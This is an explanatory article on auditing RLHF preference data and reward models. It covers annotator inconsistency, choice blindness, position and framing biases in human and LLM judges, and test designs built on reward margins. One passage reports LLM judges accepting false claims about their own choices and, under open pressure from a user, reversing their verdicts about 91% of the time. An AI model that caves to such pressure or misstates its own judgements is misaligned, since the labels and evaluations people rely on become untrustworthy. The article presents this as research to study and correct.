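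The proportions provide little evidence about moral questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers assigned the types by reading the content and deciding whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. The overall rate of inconsistency is also uncertain. It was 20% in the main analysis of PRISM (136 of 683 pairs), but 55% in a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold and included 43,933 pairs.

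PluriHarms is more useful for studying wording because it contains three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to be equivalent. In one pair, both prompts ask how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. The first refers to overriding "boron control systems" and "ignoring alarms", and the second to manipulating "boron levels" and suppressing automatic shutdown. In another, both ask how to find weaknesses in an app, one on behalf of "a security researcher" and the other from someone "studying penetration testing".

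Annotators were about equally inconsistent on the two pairs of prompts. About 24% rated the two reactor prompts more than 30 points apart, and 22% did so for the app prompts. But the average rating of the reactor prompts fell from 79.6 to 64.7 with the second wording, while the average for the app prompts barely changed, from 48.2 to 49.3. Annotators changed their ratings of the app prompts in both directions and the changes cancelled out, whereas much of the change on the reactor prompts was in one direction, so a reward model trained on the ratings could learn that shift. An audit that reports only the share of inconsistent annotators would miss this difference.

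The reactor result is limited in two ways. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so we can't know how much ratings would have varied even with identical wording. Also, a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and someone might reasonably think that "ignoring alarms" describes a more reckless plan.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey with new participants. Fifteen people rated two reworded pairs, and the average shift between wordings was 17.7 points. The difference was statistically significant for one pair (p = 0.025) but not for the other. Two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is surprisingly few if the wording moved the average on one pair by more than 15 points, as the researchers also report. With so few people and pairs, the survey can't provide an estimate of the effect, but it can serve as a model for a larger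 experiment.

They found that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the others made the verdicts stricter. In a simulation described in an appendix, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict. Compared with draws from all annotators, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half.

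This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. The measure of inconsistency is how much a person's ratings vary among prompts on the same theme, relative to how much they vary overall. Someone who rates a mild question about self-harm differently from a dangerous one will therefore look less consistent than someone who rates both at 95. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether filtering on this measure produces a better reward model.

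### Choices people don't remember making

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a method from psychology to test annotators' commitment to their choices. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. On some trials, the next page showed the reply they had chosen and asked them to justify it. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants did not object in 182 of the 200 swapped trials (91%). Psychologists call this effect choice blindness.

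The written justifications suggest that some participants still held their original preference. In 69 of the swapped trials, the reasons matched the reply the participant had chosen, even though it was no longer visible. In 42, the reasons matched the reply on the page, so the participant was defending a choice she had not made. In another 71, the reasons were too vague to trace to either reply. The 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong in an ordinary annotation job, where the software saves the first click and nobody swaps the replies. It does show that asking annotators to explain or confirm their choices is a poor way to check them.

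Asking people whether position influenced them is also unreliable. Wu recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

In a second experiment, Wu gave fifteen LLM judges a similar test. Each judge chose between two replies and explained its choice, and the next message calmly congratulated it on having chosen the other one. Nine judges corrected the mistake almost every time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Four judges were much easier to mislead when they had given their choice without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure was far more effective than a false statement. When the message said that the other reply was much better and asked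 the judge to reconsider, the typical judge changed its choice 91% of the time. A laboratory that uses LLM judges to produce labels should therefore keep anyone's opinion of the replies out of the judge's prompt.

The third experiment has the clearest lesson for an audit, which is that wrong labels can shrink a reward model's margins while barely lowering its accuracy. Wu trained reward models on a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons after reversing a random share of the labels. With 20% of the labels reversed, the accuracy of an 86-million-parameter model fell by only 2.5 percentage points, but its average margin had already halved at 16%. For a two-billion-parameter model, the margin halved at about 33%.

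Accuracy doesn't show the damage because it measures only which reply scores higher, and random errors shrink the margins without changing that. Reversing 30% of the labels at random cuts a fitted margin of 1 to 0.37. The smaller margins matter in practice. When Wu used the damaged models to pick the best of up to 64 replies, the chosen replies got worse as the share of reversed labels grew. With half the labels reversed, they were no better than randomly chosen ones, although the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from.

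The effect of labeling errors depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both the smaller and the larger model, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Position and wording also have the most influence on close comparisons. But the experiment reversed every label in the affected group, which is much harsher than a bias that reverses only some of them.

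Accuracy is even less reliable for detecting a systematic shift in annotators' choices. Developers usually measure it on comparisons held out from the same dataset. If a phrase shifted the choices in the training labels, it also shifted them in the held-out labels, so a model that has learned the shift will predict the held-out labels more accurately.

### Annotators under strain

Bias can also come from the annotator's condition. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that annotators who spend weeks reading distressing material may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional comfort, which would be a long-term carry-over effect. Their evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that this strain changes how people rank chatbot replies.

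In their example, 20% of the labels come from annotators under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting reply by 15 percentage points. The overall probability therefore rises by 3 points. A pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47, and the fitted margin moves from 0 to 0.12.

Reinforcement learning could enlarge it. In an idealised version of the final training stage, training multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. Both 0.12 and 0.1 are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values.

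Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose testing the idea with 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases. A researcher would collect at least five replies to each prompt from several models and measure features such as how early the reply offers comfort and how soon it turns to practical advice. The hypothesis predicts unusually strong comfort on the distressing prompts and none on the neutral ones. They also propose a pilot on three successive training stages of the open model Tülu 3 to see whether the measurements are reliable.

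Such a pattern would not be enough to establish the cause, since a company might have trained its chatbot to be comforting on purpose. The direct test is to check whether the same annotators come to favour comforting replies as they see more distressing material. This requires the annotators' identities and work histories, which probably only their employers have.

### When an LLM judge does the labelling

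Replacing annotators with an LLM judge removes fatigue but not position effects. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had Google's PaLM 2 models compare pairs of summaries, then swapped the summaries and asked again. The largest model chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest for 56%. The largest usually favoured the first summary and the smaller ones the second. To label their training data, Lee and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities. This balances position effects within each pair, whereas random order balances them only across a dataset, but it takes twice as much computation.

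Newer judges vary widely in how much they favor one position over the other. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first reply's win rate was from 50% for 21 judges. The distance was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. It was at least 5 points for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, although the researchers had predicted that reasoning models would stay below 5.

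A judge can change many verdicts when the replies swap places, even if it has no overall lean towards either position. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgements of replies that contain advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31% of the time on average, and the best of them 24%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that inconsistency occurs mostly on close pairs and doesn't correlate with how strongly a judge favours the first position. An audit should report the inconsistency rate, to show how much of the signal is unreliable, and the lean, to show which way the labels would move if the order were held fixed.

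A judge's preference for one position can be extreme. In tests on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders for 794 pairs, and the first position in both orders for only one. The counts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were much more balanced, at 68 and 38. The task also matters. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of the pairs in one collection of long texts. Because the differences are this large, a laboratory has to measure its own judge on its own kind of data.

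Position can also distort the rate at which the judge agrees with people, which developers use to justify replacing them. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports that agreement rose from 63.0% to 69.3% when the reply that people had preferred moved from first place to second. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), the order was random and people's preferred reply came second almost exactly half the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second reply in more than 60% of cases. If the replies were shuffled after people had chosen, the even split was guaranteed and can't show whether position affected people's choices too.

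Scoring one reply at a time doesn't fully solve the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which the instructions list the possible scores can influence the score a judge gives, and that the direction of the effect depends on the model. Neither swapping replies nor reordering scores addresses framing effects, because the judge reads the same prompt every time.

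### Running the audit

The best time to audit preference data is while people are producing it. An auditor should begin by reading a sample of rows, since simple errors can do more harm than psychological biases. Wu mentions a scoring bug in the popular UltraFeedback dataset whose correction changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data manually, months after its release.

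The five checks below each vary one thing and keep everything else the same.

| Check | How to run it | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Show an annotator the same comparison again in a later session | Random answers and unstable opinions | A bias that affects both answers equally |
| Swapped display order | Assign the order at random and save it with each label | Position effects | Effects of wording |
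| Reworded equivalents | Randomly give annotators one of two wordings of the same prompt or guideline | Framing effects | Any bias common to both wordings |
| Varied defaults | Randomly preselect the first reply, the second or neither | Default effects in the interface | Biases in how people judge the replies |
| Varied item sequence | Place the same comparison after different earlier items | Carry-over effects | Strain that builds up over weeks |

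The first check is to repeat some items unchanged, which shows how much annotators' answers vary on identical questions. If 15% of choices flip on an identical repeat and 17% flip after a rewording, the rewording probably had little effect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of a job with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

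They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to catch someone who clicks at random, but not to rank the other annotators by consistency. An annotator who is consistent on 16 of 20 repeats has a rate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Swapping the order is harder with people than with a language model, because people may remember the pair. *FiRE* (2026), a project on judging translations, left human annotators out of its swap test for this reason. An auditor can instead show each annotator the pair only once and vary the order between annotators. Suppose 82% choose a reply when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. Converted to margins, these are 1.5 and 0.5. Their average, 1.0, is the true preference, and half their difference, 0.5, is the bonus for coming first. An auditor would need about 1,800 judgements for an 80% chance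 of detecting a bonus as small as the gap in HelpSteer2-Preference.

Rewordings need the most care. Ghafouri and colleagues give "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" as an invalid pair, because the second adds a requirement. They accept a pair in which one version asks how "harmful" a prompt is and the other asks how "dangerous" it is, but a request for insults could be harmful without being dangerous. Several people who don't know the purpose of the test should judge whether the two wordings in each pair are equivalent. The auditor should report both the average shift in the labels and the share of people who changed their answers, because only the average shows whether the labels move in one direction.

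There is little evidence on defaults in annotation software. Lambert writes that the effects of subtle interface changes on users are not well studied. A default could be a preselected button or the starting point of a slider. Comparing the groups given each of the two defaults with a group given none shows which default changed people's choices. If the choices differ between the groups, the simplest remedy is to require annotators to make an active choice.

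None of these checks can establish that annotators understand the question as the designers intended. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" may answer consistently across repeats, orders and wordings. Detecting such misunderstandings requires interviewing annotators or comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

### What a published dataset can't show

Many auditors work with a dataset that someone else collected, which often contains only a prompt, a reply marked "chosen" and a reply marked "rejected". If the publisher has discarded the display order, no analysis of the labels can separate the preference from the position effect. Suppose 72% of the labels for some kind of comparison favour one reply. A true margin of 1 with a bonus of 0.5, a margin of 0.94 with no bonus, and a margin of 2 with a bonus of 2.2 would all produce that share. If the order was fixed,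 even the sign of the preference is uncertain.

Without annotator identities, an auditor who finds two conflicting labels can't tell whether one person changed her mind, which would be a reason to doubt the label, or two people disagreed, which might reflect a real difference in values. The auditor also can't tell whether a few prolific annotators account for a pattern, or in what order anyone saw the items. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that datasets often include timestamps, but that annotator identities are not reliably available and records of earlier assignments are usually missing. Timestamps can show that choices changed after a certain date, but the cause could be new guidelines, a new mix of prompts, or a change in the annotators.

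The data does include the wording of the prompts, so an auditor can search for similar questions in different words and compare the labels. But these are not matched pairs, because different users wrote the prompts and the replies usually differ too. A better option is to reword a few hundred prompts without changing their meaning, keep the replies the same, and pay new annotators to label both versions, recording who they are and the order in which they see the replies. The results would show how people like the original annotators respond to the wording, but not what the original annotators saw on their screens, so any position effect in the old labels would remain unknown.

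## Building a controlled test for a reward model

A reward model is in some ways easier to test than a person. An auditor can give it both versions of every item, and it gives almost exactly the same score each time it is run on the same text. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reran three reward models on a different type of chip and at higher numerical precision, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher. The hard parts are choosing which scores to compare and making sure that the two versions of an item differ only in the feature under test.

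### Why the test compares margins

A lower score under one wording is not in itself evidence of a framing effect, because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the margins between replies to the same prompt. To see why, take a trained reward model r and make a second one, r′, by adding a number c(x) that can differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for every reply to a given prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

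When an annotator has chosen y⁺ over y⁻, the loss depends only on the margin between them. Under r′ that margin is

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = [r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The constant cancels, so the two models have the same loss on every row of the dataset and training doesn't favor either. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can often fit even unlimited data equally well.

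The constant doesn't affect the chatbot either, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) points out. In the idealised version of the final training stage, the policy weights each reply by its probability under the starting model times e^(r(x, y)/λ), where λ is again the drift penalty. Adding c(x) multiplies the weight of every reply to that prompt by the same factor, e^(c(x)/λ), which cancels when the weights are scaled to probabilities that add up to 1.

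The table applies this to the disease problem. The second model gives the same scores as the first, except that every score is 2 higher under the wording that counts deaths.

| Model | Wording | Score for the certain programme | Score for the gamble | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 saved | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| First | 400 die | 0.7 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Second | 200 saved | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
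| Second | 400 die | 2.7 | 3.3 | −0.6 |

Going by raw scores, the mention of deaths makes the certain programme less attractive to the first model and more attractive to the second. But the two models predict the same human choices and would train the same chatbot. The difference between the margins is 1.4 for both, so that is the number to report. With A and B for the two replies and x₁ and x₂ for the two wordings, it is

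framing effect = [r(x₁, A) − r(x₁, B)] − [r(x₂, A) − r(x₂, B)]

Some reward models learn from ratings, such as helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, instead of comparisons. Their training penalises any gap between score and rating, which pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating, so the constant is no longer free. Comparisons between replies to different prompts would also determine the constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows such comparisons, but the usual preference dataset has one prompt per row and so contains none. Even a dataset with some of them might not cover the comparison an auditor needs. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a model that has seen poems compared only with poems and code only with code, and so has no basis for scoring a poem against a piece of code.

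In practice, raw scores carry some information about prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to pick the best 30% of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts. The chosen responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. When the researchers first subtracted each prompt's average score, calculated from a separate set of responses, the selections got worse for all six models. On a second dataset, people's average ratings hardly differed between prompts, but 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores was between prompts. If a reply's raw score falls when an auditor rewords the prompt, the cause could be a different assessment of the reply or this unexplained variation between prompts, and the auditor can't tell which from the score.

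Margins also need a common scale before an auditor can compare them with human results. In theory, a Bradley-Terry margin is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one reply to the other, but a trained model may be overconfident. An auditor can correct for this by taking comparisons that people have already judged and finding the multiplier k for which sigmoid(k × margin) best predicts their choices. If 73% of people agree with the model where its margin is 2, k is about 0.5, and a framing effect of 1.4 on the model's scale is 0.7 on the human scale. This step is essential for models that learned from ratings, because their scores are in rating points.

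### Turning human experiments into prompts and replies

Each human experiment becomes a set of prompts, a pair of replies to score, and a calculation.

| Effect | What changes between versions | Replies to score | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | The prompt counts survivors or deaths | One recommending each programme | Difference between the two margins |
| Position, for a model that scores one reply at a time | The order in which the prompt lists the options | One recommending each option | Half the difference between the two margins |
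| Position, for a pairwise model or LLM judge | The order of the two replies | Both replies together | Half the difference between the log-odds in the two orders |
| Carry-over | The case that comes earlier in the conversation | One for and one against acting in the later case | Difference between the two margins |
| Default | What happens if the person does nothing | One recommending each option | Difference between the two margins |
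| Harsher judgement of acts | Whether the harm comes from an act or an omission | "That was wrong" and "That wasn't wrong" | Difference between the two margins |

In a framing test, the replies have to be identical under both wordings of the prompt. "I'd choose Programme A" fits either wording, but "I'd choose Programme A, because it saves 200 people" repeats the language of one prompt and clashes with the other. An auditor could also keep the prompt fixed and score two replies that recommend the same programme, one mentioning the people it saves and the other the people who die. That comparison is valid because both scores come from the same prompt, but it measures whether the reward model scores positive phrasing higher. The human experiments instead measured whether wording changes which programme people pick.

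A reward model that scores each reply separately can't favour the first reply shown, but it can still favour replies that recommend whichever option the prompt mentions first. Suppose a nurse asks whether to report a colleague's mistake or speak to him privately. The reply that recommends reporting outscores the other by 1.1 when the prompt lists reporting first and by 0.5 when it lists reporting second. As with annotators, the average of the two margins, 0.8, is the preference for reporting, and half their difference, 0.3, is the position effect. For a pairwise model, the same calculation uses the log-odds of choosing the reply that recommends reporting, measured with the replies in each order.

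In the simplest carry-over test, the user describes the footbridge case, the assistant answers that pushing the man would be wrong, and the user then describes the switch case. The auditor scores final replies for and against diverting the trolley, and compares the difference between the scores with the difference when the switch case is presented alone. The test also needs two other controls. One begins with an unrelated question of similar length, because any earlier exchange makes the prompt longer. The other begins with an equally grim story in which nobody has a choice to make, because any story about death might make the model more cautious.

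A further difficulty is that people reach their own verdict in the earlier case, but here the auditor supplies it. A reward model may simply give higher scores to assistants that don't contradict themselves. The auditor can check for this by running the test again with the opposite verdict, that pushing the man is acceptable. If the margin for diverting the trolley moves by the same amount in the other direction, the model is probably rewarding consistency. That would differ from the effect in people, where condemnation spread to the second case but approval did not.

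To test for default effects, one prompt might say that a hospital will keep a patient in a drug trial unless she withdraws, and the other that it will drop her unless she signs up again. The reward model scores the same two replies under both prompts, one in favor of taking part and one against. If the scores shift because the model treats the default as a recommendation, adding a sentence that says the hospital chose the default at random should reduce the shift.

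Many LLM judges return only a verdict or a grade, so the tester can only estimate the probability coarsely, by asking repeatedly and averaging the answers. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten grades per response from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, between a quarter and just over a third of the pairs they wanted to rank still tied. Small shifts will be hard to detect with such a judge.

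### Four versions of one dilemma

Testing for omission bias and yes-no bias requires more than two prompts. In this version of the sluice keeper example, the east village has more residents than the west one, and outcome E means that the east village stays dry. The auditor writes two stories. In one, the flood is heading east, so opening the sluice saves the east village. In the other, it is heading west, so opening the sluice floods the east village. Each story is used twice, once ending with "Should the keeper open the sluice?" and once with "Should the keeper leave the sluice closed?" For each of the four prompts, the auditor scores the replies "Yes" and "No" and subtracts the "No" score from the "Yes" score.

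To analyse the results, let a be +1 if "yes" means acting and −1 if it means doing nothing. Let s be +1 if "yes" leads to outcome E and −1 if it leads to the opposite. The margins here are invented.

| Flood is heading | Question | a | s | Yes-minus-no margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | Should the keeper open the sluice? | + | + | −0.4 |
| West | Should the keeper open the sluice? | + | − | −1.6 |
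| West | Should the keeper leave the sluice closed? | − | + | 0.6 |
| East | Should the keeper leave the sluice closed? | − | − | −0.2 |

Each margin is the sum of four influences:

margin = word + a × action + s × outcome + a × s × interaction

Four margins are enough to solve for the four unknowns. The word effect is the plain average. For the others, the auditor multiplies each margin by the matching sign before averaging:

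word effect = (−0.4 − 1.6 + 0.6 − 0.2) / 4 = −0.4

action effect = (−0.4 − 1.6 − 0.6 + 0.2) / 4 = −0.6

outcome preference = (−0.4 + 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.5

interaction = (−0.4 + 1.6 − 0.6 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.1

This model has a bias of 0.4 towards "no", whatever the question asks. It also has a bias of 0.6 against opening the sluice, whichever village that would save, which is omission bias. Its preference of 0.5 for saving the larger village is one most people would call a reasonable moral preference, not a bias. Because the omission bias is stronger than this preference, the model slightly favours letting the larger village flood when the water is heading that way.

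The product a × s is +1 in both prompts where the flood is heading east and −1 in both where it is heading west, so the interaction measures whether the lean towards "no" depends on the story. Here the lean is 0.3 in one story and 0.5 in the other, so the average of 0.4 describes both fairly well. If the interaction were 1.0, the average would describe neither, and the auditor should look for something odd in the text of one story.

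### Why two versions aren't enough

A simpler design keeps only the two prompts that ask about opening the sluice, and counts a model as biased if it answers "no" to both. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) build a benchmark on this design in *OMIT the Action*. The design can't distinguish bias from a habit of saying "no", which would produce the same answers.

In the example, the two margins are −0.4 and −1.6. Their average, −1.0, is the sum of the word effect and the action effect, which these two margins alone can't separate. Suppose one model has a bias of 1.0 towards "no" and none against acting, while another has a bias of 1.0 against acting and none towards either word. If both favour outcome E by 0.6, both produce exactly −0.4 and −1.6. The questions about leaving the sluice closed distinguish the two models, because the first again gives −0.4 and −1.6, while the second gives 1.6 and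 0.4.

The distinction matters to a developer because asking for answers in full sentences might fix the verbal habit but would probably leave the aversion to acting in place. Cheung, Maier and Lieder rewrote dilemmas in logically equivalent forms to test chatbots for both biases, as Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

Other pairs of prompts fail in other ways. For instance, keeping one story and reversing the question isolates the lean towards "no" in that story, but it adds the action effect to the outcome preference. When the flood is heading east, the action effect is −0.6 and the outcome preference is 0.5, so an auditor would find −0.1 and might conclude that the model had no strong views about the dilemma.

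The four-version design can't show whether the word effect comes from the word "no" itself or from a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these by replacing the words with neutral labels. In half of the prompts "A" means yes and "B" means no, and in the other half the meanings are swapped. Any preference for the letter "A" then averages out, leaving only a pull towards agreeing or disagreeing. The chatbot GPT-5.6-Luna, with its reasoning turned off, had a contrast of only −0.08 in an ordinary yes/no test, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull. With neutral labels, its pull towards agreeing was 0.42.

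The questions also have to be true opposites. Someone who thinks the keeper may do either could consistently answer "no" to both "Should the keeper open the sluice?" and "Should the keeper leave it closed?", since neither is a duty. The prompt should state that the keeper must do one or the other and ask which is better. Questions about what is permissible are also unsuitable, because both options can be permissible.

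### Labels and places in a list

The labels a prompt gives its options can change the result of an experiment. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated a study by Takemoto in which language models decided what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Takemoto's prompts labelled the two options "Case 1" and "Case 2", and he used the choices to estimate how strongly each model favoured, for example, the young over the old or humans over pets. Oh and Demberg first reproduced his results for a small model, Llama 2 7B. They then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the 50,000 scenarios. The model now almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

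This result was suspicious because a model that always picks the second option should show no preferences if every kind of victim appears equally often in each position. Oh and Demberg checked Takemoto's data and found that larger groups appeared under one label 6,256 times and under the other 2,086 times. In all 24,805 scenarios that contrasted acting with not acting, each choice had the same label, so a habit of choosing one label would have looked exactly like a preference about whether to intervene. When the researchers generated a balanced dataset, the preferences of some models nearly vanished. One version of the open model OLMo chose "Case 2" 99% of the time.

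A model may prefer a label or a position in the list, and an auditor needs two tests to distinguish these preferences. The first test swaps the labels but leaves the scenarios where they are, so that the first scenario becomes "Case 2". The second swaps the scenarios but leaves the labels in place. A model that always picks the first scenario in the list will choose a different scenario only in the second test, while a model that always picks "Case 1" will do so in both. Mistral 7B changed its answer for 10% of items in the first test and 78% in the second. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for a label, but the pattern fits a preference for a position better.

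Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in this part of the study, was steadier, but only 12.6% of its answers were the same across all 16 versions of the prompt, which differed in trivial ways such as the punctuation between sections. Its answers were most stable when choosing between humans and pets and least stable when the victims differed only in gender. Oh and Demberg also included scenarios with an obvious answer, in which one option killed people and the other spared them. An auditor should do the same, because a reward model that fails on those items probably can't handle the format, and its margins on the dilemmas mean little.

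These were chatbots that answered in words, and most were small and are now old, so a reward model could be more or less sensitive to labels. But "(A)" and "(B)" are different strings, and the model may score one higher for reasons unrelated to the scenarios. The test should therefore give each option each label equally often. It should also use several kinds of label, because an effect that appears with letters and disappears with numerals is caused by the letters. Huang tried thirteen pairs besides A and B, including numerals, symbols and the words for yes and no in four languages.

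### When choices stay the same and probabilities move

A test that records only which reply wins can miss a large shift in the scores. The clearest example comes from Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe sells for quick automated decisions. Like a reward model, Jev returns numbers instead of prose, though it isn't one itself. It takes a question and a list of options and assigns each option a probability. The option with the highest probability counts as its choice.

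In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev the disease problem 500 times with each wording. Jev chose the certain programme every time when the prompt described lives saved and 97% of the time when it described deaths, a drop of 3 points compared with 50 among Tversky and Kahneman's students. However, the average probability that Jev assigned to the gamble rose by 34 percentage points, from about 5% to about 39%. Converted to a margin, this shift is roughly 2.5, slightly more than the students' 2.2. It rarely changed Jev's choice because Jev strongly favoured the certain programme to begin with.

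Imperatrice and colleagues explain why a change in probability can matter even when the preferred option stays the same. A company might let software handle a customer's request when the probability is at least 80% and pass it to a person otherwise. A drop from 83% to 77% would then send the request to a person. Such changes matter more for reward models, because reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. In the idealised final stage, a change in the margin between two replies' scores changes how often the chatbot gives each reply, even if their ranking stays the same.

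Huang describes the problem with a formula. Let θ be the model's stance on a dilemma, m the push from the wording, and s a number that is small if the model switches abruptly from one answer to the other. The probability of choosing an option under the two wordings is then

P = sigmoid((θ ± m) / s)

With m and s both equal to 0.2, a dilemma on which the model has no stance (θ = 0) produces probabilities of 73% and 27%. At θ = 0.9, the same push produces 99.6% and 97%, so its effect is hard to see. Huang found two chatbot configurations that looked unbiased on average. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near the point of indifference on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still hardly moved, so it was robust. Gemini 3 Flash was near that point on only three, and the fitted curve suggested two large biases in opposite directions.

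A reward model's margins have no ceiling at 100%, so its scores can show a shift even when its rankings stay the same. The auditor should still include plenty of dilemmas on which the model's margin is close to zero, and report how many there were. Otherwise, there may be few reversals only because the dilemmas were easy.

### Harmless paraphrases as a noise floor

Any change to a prompt will move a margin a little. Before calling a shift a framing effect, an auditor needs to know how far margins move when the wording changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

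Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four chatbots on 2,939 personal disputes from Reddit. When the chatbots read identical text several times, their verdicts varied in 4% to 13% of cases. Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, so most of those flips were noise. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%, well above the noise.

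An auditor has to measure noise with paraphrases, because a reward model gives identical text nearly identical scores. Repeating a prompt would therefore show almost no noise and make every shift look meaningful. *reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models with 28 kinds of altered input and includes its instruction for having a language model paraphrase text while keeping the style and leaving the meaning completely unchanged. An auditor can use a similar instruction to write five versions of each wording in a framing test. Suppose the margins are 0.8, 0.5, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.9 when the prompt is worded in terms of survivors, and −0.6, −0.3, −0.8, −0.5 and −0.7 when it is worded in terms of deaths. The averages differ by 1.36, while paraphrases of the same wording never differ by more than 0.5. If the margins within each group had ranged from −1 to 1, a difference of 1.36 between two single prompts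 could easily have come from the choice of paraphrase.

The paraphrases should also cover the sentence that carries the effect, because a result could depend on one phrase. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested chatbots on a triage task in which the user mentioned wanting to save either a young or an old person. GPT-5.2 chose the young person 57% of the time without any such remark. A remark in favour of the young raised that share, but a remark in favour of the old also raised it, to between 63% and 78%. The researchers tried ten rewordings of the remark, including capital letters, filler words and synonyms, and with all of them, favouring the old still made the model more likely to choose the young person.

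Modrzejewski and Radzikowski record two averages for paraphrases, one that keeps the sign of each shift and one that ignores it. The second is never zero, even when there is no bias. If harmless rewording moves margins at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, two paraphrases will differ by an average of 0.23 when signs are ignored. A framing effect measured without signs therefore has to be larger than the same average for paraphrases to be evidence of bias. When signs are kept, the shifts from harmless rewording cancel out over many items, leaving any real bias.

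### Equivalent prompts and matched replies

Paraphrases are useful only if they mean the same thing. As *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out, if two versions might legitimately be read differently, different answers don't show a failure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a language model write their altered dilemmas, and two people then checked 100 of them with five yes-or-no questions. Both agreed that all 100 kept the central conflict, and 94% passed all five checks. The rest had small defects, such as a change of tone or a badly placed sentence.

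The four-version design needs a different check, because an error in coding a or s makes one effect look like another. Readers who don't know the test's purpose should each see one prompt and say what the keeper will do, and which village will flood, if he follows the answer "yes". If many get this wrong, the prompt is too confusing to use. Prompts that ask whether to leave something closed, or to refrain from stopping somebody, are the most likely to fail.

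A fixed advantage for one reply, such as a bonus for being longer, cancels out of the framing effect, but it can distort the outcome preference and the word effect in the four-version design. For example, a model that gives higher scores to short, common words might score "Yes" above "No" for that reason alone. Longer replies can differ in more such ways. Replies should have about the same length and tone and use words of similar frequency, and each should appear in several phrasings.

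Cancellation also fails when a reply suits one prompt better than the other. A prompt that repeats the word "saved" may raise the score of any reply containing "save", just because the reply sounds relevant. The safest replies use words that appear equally often in both versions of the prompt, or in neither. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, produced matched replies in bulk by having three language models from different companies make minimal edits, so that one model's quirks wouldn't determine the result.

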